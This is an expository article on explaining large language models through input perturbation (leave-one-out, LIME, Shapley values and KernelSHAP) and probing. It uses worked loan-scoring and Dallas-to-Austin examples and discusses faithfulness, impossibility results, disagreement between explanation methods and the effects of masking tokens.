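# Input perturbation and probing as ways to explain large language models

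## Two ways to explain what a language model does

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions, translate or write code, though nobody programmed the steps it follows. Explaining such a model means saying why it produced a particular output. Input perturbation and probing are two of many methods for doing this. Input perturbation changes, masks or deletes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Probing trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from the numbers the model computes while processing unaltered input.

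### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. To study how one works, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with Austin. A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran the same prompt on Gemma-3-4B-it, a much smaller model whose internals anyone can download, and it gave Austin a probability of 92%.

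Before the model runs, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The two downloadable models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Next, the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 2,560 numbers in Gemma and 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b.

The vectors pass through the model's layers, 34 in Gemma and 36 in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. Without it, the vector at "is" could not receive information about Dallas. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately.

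What a layer computes does not replace the vector it started from. The layer adds its result to that vector, and the next layer does the same. If h₀ is the starting vector for a token and Fₖ is whatever layer k computes, then

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

and after Gemma's last layer the vector is h₃₄ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + F₃₄(h₃₃). (Fₖ also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, through attention.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it, and information stays there unless a later layer removes it.

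The list of numbers at one token after one layer is an example of an activation. Gemma produces 34 of these lists for every token, or 87,040 numbers, which makes about 870,000 for a ten-token prompt. That is too many to read by eye. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the weights that act on it, without changing the model's behavior, so a single number in the list may not mean anything on its own. Researchers therefore look for directions in the latent space, the space of all possible activations, because a direction that combines many of the numbers can represent a concept such as Texas.

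At the top of the stack the model turns the last token's vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Software then samples a token from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. On the Dallas prompt, plain sampling from Gemma would give Austin about nine times in ten. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again to predict the next one. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 predictions, each depending on the tokens already chosen.

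### Where each method acts

Perturbation changes a model's input and observes its output. When researchers change "Dallas" to "Oakland", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Sacramento instead of Austin, so the city's name affects the answer. To measure how much, a researcher could delete the word and record how far the probability of Austin falls. If it fell from 92% to 2%, "Dallas" would have an attribution score of 90 points. An attribution score is a number for how much a part of the input contributed to the output. Scoring every word this way shows which parts of the prompt mattered.

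An attribution map cannot include Texas, because it scores only pieces of the input and Texas is not in the input. The scores also don't show how the model got from the city to the capital. A model that had memorised the pairs Dallas–Austin and Oakland–Sacramento could respond to the change of city in the same way as a model that worked out the state. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku uses both a two-step route and a shortcut, but they had to look inside the model to find it. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue more generally in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that a record of inputs and outputs, however good, is not enough to establish the mechanism between them.

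In probing, the researcher leaves the prompt unchanged and tests what information can be recovered from the activation at one token and one layer. Zahedi and colleagues took a similar approach with Gemma, but used a lens rather than a trained probe. A lens uses the model's own weights to translate an activation into a ranking of vocabulary words. At the token "Dallas", Texas was among the five top-ranked words from layer 6 onward. At the final token, "is", Texas entered the top five at layer 23 and Austin only at layer 26, as one would expect if the model found the state before the capital. The results depend a good deal on the choice of lens. Across 25 questions about American cities, this lens detected the state at the city token from a median of layer 7, and an older, simpler lens only from layer 22.

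*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports a similar experiment with actual probes. Its questions follow chains of people, such as the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of someone, and the researchers used probes to identify each person in the chain. With 100 candidates for each link, guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The probes could consistently recover all four links only at the last token before the answer, with the early links in shallower layers and the later ones in deeper layers. In Gemma, by contrast, Texas was readable at "Dallas", well before the end of the prompt. Researchers have no standard place to look, so they usually search many layers and positions.

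Unlike perturbation, a probe shows what information the model has formed from the input. It detects only the property it was trained to find, and it does not show which words of the prompt that property came from or whether the model uses the information. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher needs a causal intervention, which means editing the activation while the model runs and watching the output.

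### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An easier way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Asked why it answered "Austin", the model will generate text stating that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This explanation is correct and easy to follow, but it may or may not describe the computation that produced "Austin" the first time.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge cautious. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge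 relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which the paper suggests may be the worst case.

Language models make the problem worse because they are good at sounding reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to their training, and criticizes most evaluations of models' explanations of their own behavior for checking plausibility anyway.

Explanations from perturbation and probing can also be plausible without being faithful. A map that highlights "capital", "state" and "Dallas" is plausible because a person would pick the same words, but it would look just as plausible if the method had simply favoured nouns. Faithfulness is harder to check because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with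 its own assumptions, and that the results can vary between tasks and models.

### What an outsider can see

The two methods also need different access to the model. With black-box access a person can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. White-box access adds the weights and the activations. (The same words have an older use. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a model a white box if it is simple enough to understand by inspection, like a weighted sum of a few inputs. Gemma is a black box in that sense, and yet anyone can have white-box access to it.)

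Perturbation needs only black-box access. Probing needs white-box access, which outsiders do not have to a closed model, one that the developer keeps on its own servers and offers through an app or a programming interface. Lindsey and colleagues could trace the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked at Anthropic. Zahedi and colleagues, two of them at Stanford University and one independent, used an open model, Gemma, to test the same route. Probing can need little hardware once researchers have the weights. The Gemma readings took one to four seconds per prompt on a laptop, and OpenAI says the much larger gpt-oss-120b, with 116.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

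Some black-box services return only the generated text. The tester then can't see the 92% figure either, and has to estimate it by asking the same question many times. So an outsider who wants to explain a closed model has only a rougher form of perturbation and the model's descriptions of itself. Probing results from an open model may suggest how a closed one works, but they are direct evidence only about the open model.

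### The usual division of labour

Textbooks and surveys tend to assign the two approaches to different kinds of model. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) present LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score input features, as ways to relate inputs to outputs "for structured data" (data with fixed fields, like a row in a bank's records). For large transformers, their chapter turns to methods that examine the model's internals. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) write more bluntly in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that the surge in model scale "renders traditional explanation methods unsuitable". They argue that prompted models rely on reasoning, which makes explanations of single examples less meaningful, that the computation becomes infeasible at hundreds of billions of parameters, and that the models' inner workings are too complex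 to be captured by a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the large one.

Only the amount of computation an explanation needs follows directly from the model's size. Whether a single example is worth explaining depends on what the model is doing with it. Size is a weaker argument against surrogates than it looks, because a LIME-style surrogate has to imitate the model only near one input, where even a very large model may behave quite simply.

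The comparison also mixes several differences together. Zhao and colleagues divide language models into two groups. The first contains models of up to about a billion parameters, such as BERT, which developers adjust on labelled examples for one task, often sorting texts into a few classes. The second contains models with billions of parameters, such as GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, which people steer with prompts and which reply in free text. The groups therefore differ in size, training and output. Comparing language models with models that use structured data changes the type of input as well. If perturbation works well on a small credit-scoring model but poorly on a chatbot, any of these four differences could be responsible.

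| Model and use | Size | Input | Output | Trained for this one task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Small | Fixed fields | One score | Yes |
| BERT adjusted to classify reviews | Under a billion parameters | Free text | One label | Yes |
| Large language model given table rows | Billions | Fixed fields, written out as text | One label | Not necessarily |
| Chatbot answering a question | Billions | Free text | Many tokens | No |

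Published studies provide examples of the third row. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applies SHAP to four language models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters that predicted bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of licences from tables, and compares the scores with the models' own explanations. The models predicted poorly, with an average AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. SHAP could still assign scores to their inputs. *TabSHAP* (2026) does something similar but treats each field of the table as one unit, because an entry such as "Age: 50" would otherwise be split into four tokens whose separate scores mean little. It is designed for tables with around 20 fields, which is similar to the setting in which such methods were developed.

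The second row of the table suggests the opposite. Under their heading for smaller, single-task models, Zhao and colleagues list two common criticisms of perturbation. It tends to produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a model may stay highly confident even after so many words have been removed that the rest is nonsense. Perturbing free text was therefore already a problem before models became very large. Researchers were also already examining models' internals, since much of the probing work in the same survey concerns BERT.

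## How input perturbation works, and why it suits small models with fixed features

Suppose a bank uses a small model to score loan applications between 0 and 1. One applicant has a high income and low debt, and the model gives a score of 0.8. To find out how much each feature contributed, an analyst runs the model again with one or both absent.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
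| High income only | 0.5 |
| Low debt only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Together the two features raise the score by 0.6. Three common methods (leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values) can use these four numbers to calculate how much income contributed, but each gives a different answer.

Most models cannot run with an empty field, so the analyst has to replace an absent feature with something. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into a result for each feature. Here, v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S keep their real values and all others are absent. For the loan, v(∅) = 0.2 and v({income, debt}) = 0.8.

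### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

scoreᵢ = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

Income gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and debt gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. These scores sum to 0.8, but the two features together raised the output by only 0.6. On its own, high income adds 0.3 and low debt adds 0.1. The other 0.2 is an interaction, a gain that appears only when both are present. Removing either feature removes this gain, so leave-one-out counts it twice. The method can also give features too little credit. If either feature alone were enough for a score of 0.8, removing just one would change nothing, and both would get zero.

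For images, the method is usually called occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply and changed the classifier's top answer to "tennis ball". The classifier was therefore using the dog and not just the background.

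Covert and colleagues describe occlusion as setting the absent features to zero. In tabular data, zero can be a poor substitute for an absent value. An applicant with zero debt is better off than one with low debt, so removing debt this way could make the application look stronger. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar point about gender, where the meaning of zero depends on how the column is coded. Using the average value instead avoids that problem, but then a person of average height gets a score of zero for height, however much the model relies on height.

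### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME creates thousands of altered copies of one input, each with a random selection of features absent, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear surrogate g to the results. If z′ᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, the surrogate is

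g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_M z′_M

and LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original input x. The factor π makes close copies count more than distant ones, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The weights w₁ to w_M are the explanation. LIME keeps it short by limiting how many weights can be nonzero.

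The loan has only four possible copies. Suppose σ is set so that a copy missing one feature counts half as much as the original, and a copy missing both counts a quarter as much. The best-fitting line then gives income a score of 0.43 and debt 0.23. With a much smaller σ, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of 0.5 and 0.3. With a very large σ, they approach 0.4 and 0.2. The analyst chooses σ, and nothing in the loan model determines the right value.

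An "absent" feature means something different for each kind of data. In text, LIME drops the word. In an image, it turns a patch of similar pixels grey. In a table, as Covert and colleagues describe, it replaces the feature's value with another of that feature's values, and for a number such as income it normally draws from a different band. "Without high income" therefore means "with an income from some other band", so the explanation depends on where the bands begin and end. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work on SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, in which choices such as grouping ages into bands shifted the importance scores. In some of those experiments, the trained model stayed the same and only the representation of the input changed.

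LIME can expose faults that are not apparent from accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that one prediction depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would not help it elsewhere.

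This kind of surrogate cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", hiding patches one by one will not reveal why, because the tone is a property of the whole image. A linear surrogate also fits badly where the model is highly nonlinear close to the input, but an analyst can measure the error by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's on the altered copies.

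### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When they are used to explain a model, the features are the players and the rise in the model's output is the payoff. The features join one at a time, and the method credits each with the change in output when it joins. That change depends on the order in which the features join, so the method averages it over all orders.

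The two features in the loan example can join in two orders. If income joins first, it adds 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5) and debt then adds another 0.3. If debt joins first, it adds 0.1 and income then adds 0.5. Income's average is (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4 and debt's is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. These sum to 0.6 because each feature gets half of the interaction that leave-one-out counted twice.

For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

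φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the standard argument for this formula, that it alone satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. A player who adds the same amount to every group must receive that amount. Renaming the players must not change their shares. If two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in the two games. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a similar uniqueness result to argue that methods of this kind should all use Shapley values, and they called their version SHAP.

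The uniqueness result holds only for a given definition of v(S), which makes it weaker than it sounds. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, so knowing that the applicant's income is high also changes the debt we expect them to have. This expectation is hard to compute, so their practical method, KernelSHAP, fills in the absent features from other people's records, whatever the values in S. The two definitions agree when the features are independent, but income and debt rarely are. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that having so many definitions makes the uniqueness result meaningless, and they point out that some versions give credit to features the model never uses. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a feature with a coefficient of zero in a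 linear model gets as much credit as the feature it is correlated with.

### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every possible set of features, which means 2ᴹ sets. That is four for the loan, 128 for seven features and more than a million for twenty. KernelSHAP reduces the work by testing a sample of the sets and fitting a linear surrogate to the results, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that the surrogate's weights are the Shapley values if a set with k features present counts by

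π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With seven features, a set of one or six counts ten times as much as a set of three or four. When k is 0 or M the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly with no features present and with all of them.

For the loan, this fixes the starting point at 0.2 and forces the two scores to sum to 0.6. Within those limits, the surrogate fits the outputs with one feature present as closely as possible. Those outputs were 0.3 and 0.1 above the starting point. These gains sum to only 0.4, so the best fit adds 0.1 to each, giving scores of 0.4 and 0.2. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer model runs than sampling the orders directly.

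| Method | Income | Low debt | Sum | Usual meaning of "absent" in a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Zero or another fixed value |
| LIME, with the σ above | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.67 | A random value from another band |
| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Values from other people's records |

(The sum for LIME reflects rounding. The loan example uses the same four outputs for all three methods. In practice, the different meanings of "absent" would change the outputs as well.)

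### When the scores are informative

The loan model is easy to explain for several reasons.

A small model that scores applicants has few features, and they are the same for every applicant. With seven features, an analyst can test all 128 subsets, which leaves no sampling error. With twenty, 3,000 samples cover less than 0.3% of the subsets. Fixed features also make explanations comparable across applicants, since "income" refers to the same field on every form.

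There is also a sensible way to remove a feature from these models. The newsgroup classifier took only a list of words as input, so leaving out a word still gave it an ordinary input. Removing a feature from tabular data is a little harder, because filling the gap from other people's records can produce an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, unlike anyone in the training data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this with a model that discriminates against real applicants but not artificial ones. LIME and SHAP will then produce harmless-looking explanations. Masking words in a prompt also creates out-of-distribution inputs, which are often much stranger than the artificial applicants.

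The model returns one number, so the drop in its output is easy to measure, but the analyst still has to choose the right number to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that explanations of a probability, its log-odds and the final decision can disagree about which feature matters most, and even about whether a feature helped or hurt. In the loan example, if the bank accepts scores above 0.6, the applicant needs both features, and each gets half the credit for the acceptance. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.4 and keeps the same model, high income is enough by itself and gets all the credit. LIME involves a similar choice. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, a straight line fitted to probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1, and fitting it to logits solves this but gives weights that no longer describe changes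 in probability. A chatbot's reply has no obvious single number to explain, which makes it harder to fit a surrogate to generated text.

Input perturbation runs the model thousands of times, so each run has to take little compute, and this is where the size of the model matters most directly. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. They took about ten minutes to explain one prediction from Inception, a neural network for images.

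Finally, the features interact only mildly. If they did not interact at all, each would add the same amount whatever else was present, and all three methods would give the same scores. Strong interactions make any single score per feature misleading. In a user study, Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For the patient with both, leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley values are +1 each. People who knew the rule divided the credit much more like the Shapley values than like LIME's scores. But a different rule, in which each symptom adds one point regardless of the other, would also give Shapley values of +1 each.

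### What a Shapley value cannot tell the applicant

Even when a small model meets all the conditions, its Shapley values may not provide the information somebody wants. Suppose a bank's score depends on income alone. An applicant who earns $50,000 gets 0.6, and the average over past applicants is 0.4, so the Shapley value of income is 0.2. The applicant can't tell from this value whether a raise would help. It is 0.2 whether the score is rising or falling at $50,000, because it compares the applicant's score with the average for past applicants, not with the score of somebody who earns slightly more.

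Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general theorem. It concerns methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores always sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

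SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the input) do not have both.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature is continuous near the input, and the baseline includes some values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. Income in dollars would qualify but yes-or-no features would not, although the researchers say the same argument works for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. This is true of moderate-sized neural networks but not of linear models, for which the methods work correctly.

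The user then faces a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the model on which the user's rule does worst. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

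specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and rejects the null 90% of the time gets a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. By the theorem, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The proof works much like the $50,000 example. It starts with any behaviour near the input and any target score for a feature. Under completeness and linearity, the feature's score depends on the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output over the baseline. Changing the model only outside the neighbourhood of the input can shift that average until the score equals the target. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have identical scores, and a user who sees only the scores cannot tell them apart.

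One survey, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), misdescribes this result as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem is about what users can learn from methods that meet them. The survey's description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated.

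### Testing the theorem on small models

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary trained models cause the same trouble. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten small neural networks and explained 20 test examples per network.

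They set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user says whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In the spurious-feature task, the user says whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature. To find the right answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each example, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tables, simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did much better, though they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing. Most of the tables had roughly ten features and the networks were small, which are conditions that favour perturbation.

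People use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change, though a defender could fairly say it was never meant for that. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

If the question is what happens when income rises a little, the analyst can raise the income a little and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this direct approach comes with a guarantee. Suppose the output can change no faster than L per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to know whether it moves by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. With n random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

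1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries to reach a sensitivity above 90%, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The direct approach also perturbs inputs, and it succeeds because it tests a specific question, whereas SHAP condenses many different changes into one number.

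### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had run into disagreements between methods. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

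Nearly all of them (24 of 25) thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs. By that standard, leave-one-out and Shapley values agree about the loan, since both methods rank income first and give the two features positive scores. They disagree about the patient with fever and cough, where the two methods give scores of opposite sign.

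To measure how common this is, the researchers compared six methods on several models. One model was a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants to predict their risk category in COMPAS, an American system that estimates the risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. KernelSHAP tested all 128 sets of features, so a shortage of samples cannot explain its disagreements with the others.

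Disagreement between methods does not show that any of them is wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces much of it to how methods treat interactions and correlated features. Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with matching predictions can get different scores from the same method, SHAP. Two models can use different features to reach the same answer, so this is not a fault in SHAP, but an explanation of one accurate model may not hold for another.

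In practice, people choose between conflicting explanations for weak reasons. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, the common reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Krishna and colleagues also found that 86% of respondents either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to settle disagreements in their own work, but that figure comes from only 14 people.

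The same experiments give little support to the idea that disagreement simply grows with model size. On the same tables, disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network compared with a simple logistic regression. It was severe for a modest classifier of news sentences, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Yet on ResNet-18, an image network far larger than the ones for tables, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole patches of the image, had a correlation of 0.90. On the same network, the correlation between two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels was 0.001.

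## What goes wrong when words are masked in a prompt

Removing "Dallas" from "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" leaves ungrammatical text. If the probability of "Austin" then falls, the cause may be the missing information or the broken grammar. Some words and sentences also matter only in combination, so scoring each one separately can mislead even if every altered prompt reads naturally.

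### One model tuned in two ways

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual masked text is for two versions of Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version (trained it further) on labelled examples from the dataset it would classify. The datasets were SST-2 and IMDB, which contain positive and negative film reviews, and AG-News, which contains news stories on four topics. The other version was Google's standard instruction-tuned Gemma, which was trained to follow instructions in general and classified the same texts with no training on the datasets.

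A language model assigns any text a likelihood, based on the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For each model and dataset, the researchers computed the likelihood of 200 original examples and set a threshold so that 1% of them fell below it. They then ranked the tokens in each example with an attribution method, replaced the top 10% to 50%, and counted the altered text as out of distribution if its likelihood was below the threshold. The results for KernelSHAP on SST-2 were as follows.

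| What replaced the top-ranked tokens | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A mask token | 0% | 98.5% |
| A token for unknown words | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Nothing (the tokens were deleted) | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Nothing (the text stayed the same, but attention ignored the tokens) | 0% | 74.1% |
| New words written by another language model | 0.7% to 0.9% | 1.7% to 6.4% |

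The two models have the same size and architecture, so size cannot explain the gap. Training for the task made the difference.

The 0% probably makes the fine-tuned model look better than it is. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect an odd style. A model may therefore give a heavily masked sentence an ordinary likelihood because it has become insensitive to style, without having learned how to interpret a missing word.

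They found more evidence of the difference when they ranked the attribution methods from best to worst with seven ways of replacing tokens: the four crude ones in the table and three language models that wrote new words. All seven produced similar rankings on the fine-tuned model, but only the three language models did on the instruction-tuned model. There, the choice of a crude replacement affected which attribution method looked best.

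The test behind these rankings measures how many tokens must be replaced to change the classifier's answer. An attribution method first ranks the tokens by how strongly they favour the classifier's label over the runner-up. The researchers mask the top 10%, and an editor fills the gaps. The editor is a language model trained to make the text fit a requested label, in this case the runner-up. If the classifier's answer stays the same, the researchers mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. A more faithful token ranking should require fewer replacements. If the answer never changes, the text is scored as 50%.

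On the fine-tuned SST-2 model, with the smallest editor, random rankings needed 44.6% of the tokens on average, KernelSHAP needed 44.1%, and leave-one-out needed 35.5%. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the output changes with a token's vector, did best at 33.5%. The editor flipped 67.5% of the labels with the gradient norm's rankings but only 22% with KernelSHAP's, about the same as with random ones. Results on IMDB were similar, but on AG-News all the methods were within about two points of random.

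Unnatural text is unlikely to explain KernelSHAP's poor result, because this was the model for which masked text passed the likelihood test. Sampling error may have contributed, since even a short sentence has too many subsets to test them all. Rescaling may also have contributed. The researchers rescaled KernelSHAP's scores for the two labels separately before subtracting one from the other, which can change the order of the tokens. They did the same for Integrated Gradients, which also did no better than random, but not for the methods that did well. The result is therefore weak evidence against Shapley values in general.

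On the instruction-tuned model, the simpler methods lost much of their advantage. On SST-2, leave-one-out needed 40.8% and the gradient norm 41.4%, compared with 44.8% for random rankings. On AG-News, no method consistently beat random. All these tests involved classification, and the researchers acknowledge that an editor might flip a label by exploiting a quirk of the classifier instead of changing the meaning.

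### Why the response to a mask can be arbitrary

When masking a word lowers a model's confidence, the drop is a real fact about the model, even if the masked text is unnatural. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but see a problem in what causes the drop. People expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the training examples never contained a mask, the data did not teach the model how to respond to one, so its response depends heavily on chance details of training, such as the random initial weights.

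They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves only the mask, so each word's score is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask. Suppose the model gives "pleasant" a 0.9 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask 0.8, "pleasant" scores 0.1. If another training run produces a model that also gives "pleasant" 0.9 but gives the mask 0.3, "pleasant" scores 0.6, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

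One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Each training batch contains every example twice, once in full and once with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens removed, both with the same label. In tests on BERT, this improved accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 percentage points. However, it requires retraining the model, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The researchers who proposed it say they cannot guarantee that it removes all influence of the random starting point.

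Explanations often scored worse after the retraining. One common score, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's confidence falls when the words an explanation selects are removed. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a random search for such words lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in ordinary models but only 32 in the retrained ones. Broken text had apparently inflated the ordinary models' scores by making it easier to find words whose removal lowered the model's confidence.

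Retraining doesn't help explain a finished model, because outsiders cannot retrain a closed model and a retrained open model may behave differently from the one people use. Developers can, however, train a model to handle masking from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It learned to restore text in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked, so masked tokens are a normal part of its input. A token's score is the change in the output's logit when that token is masked.

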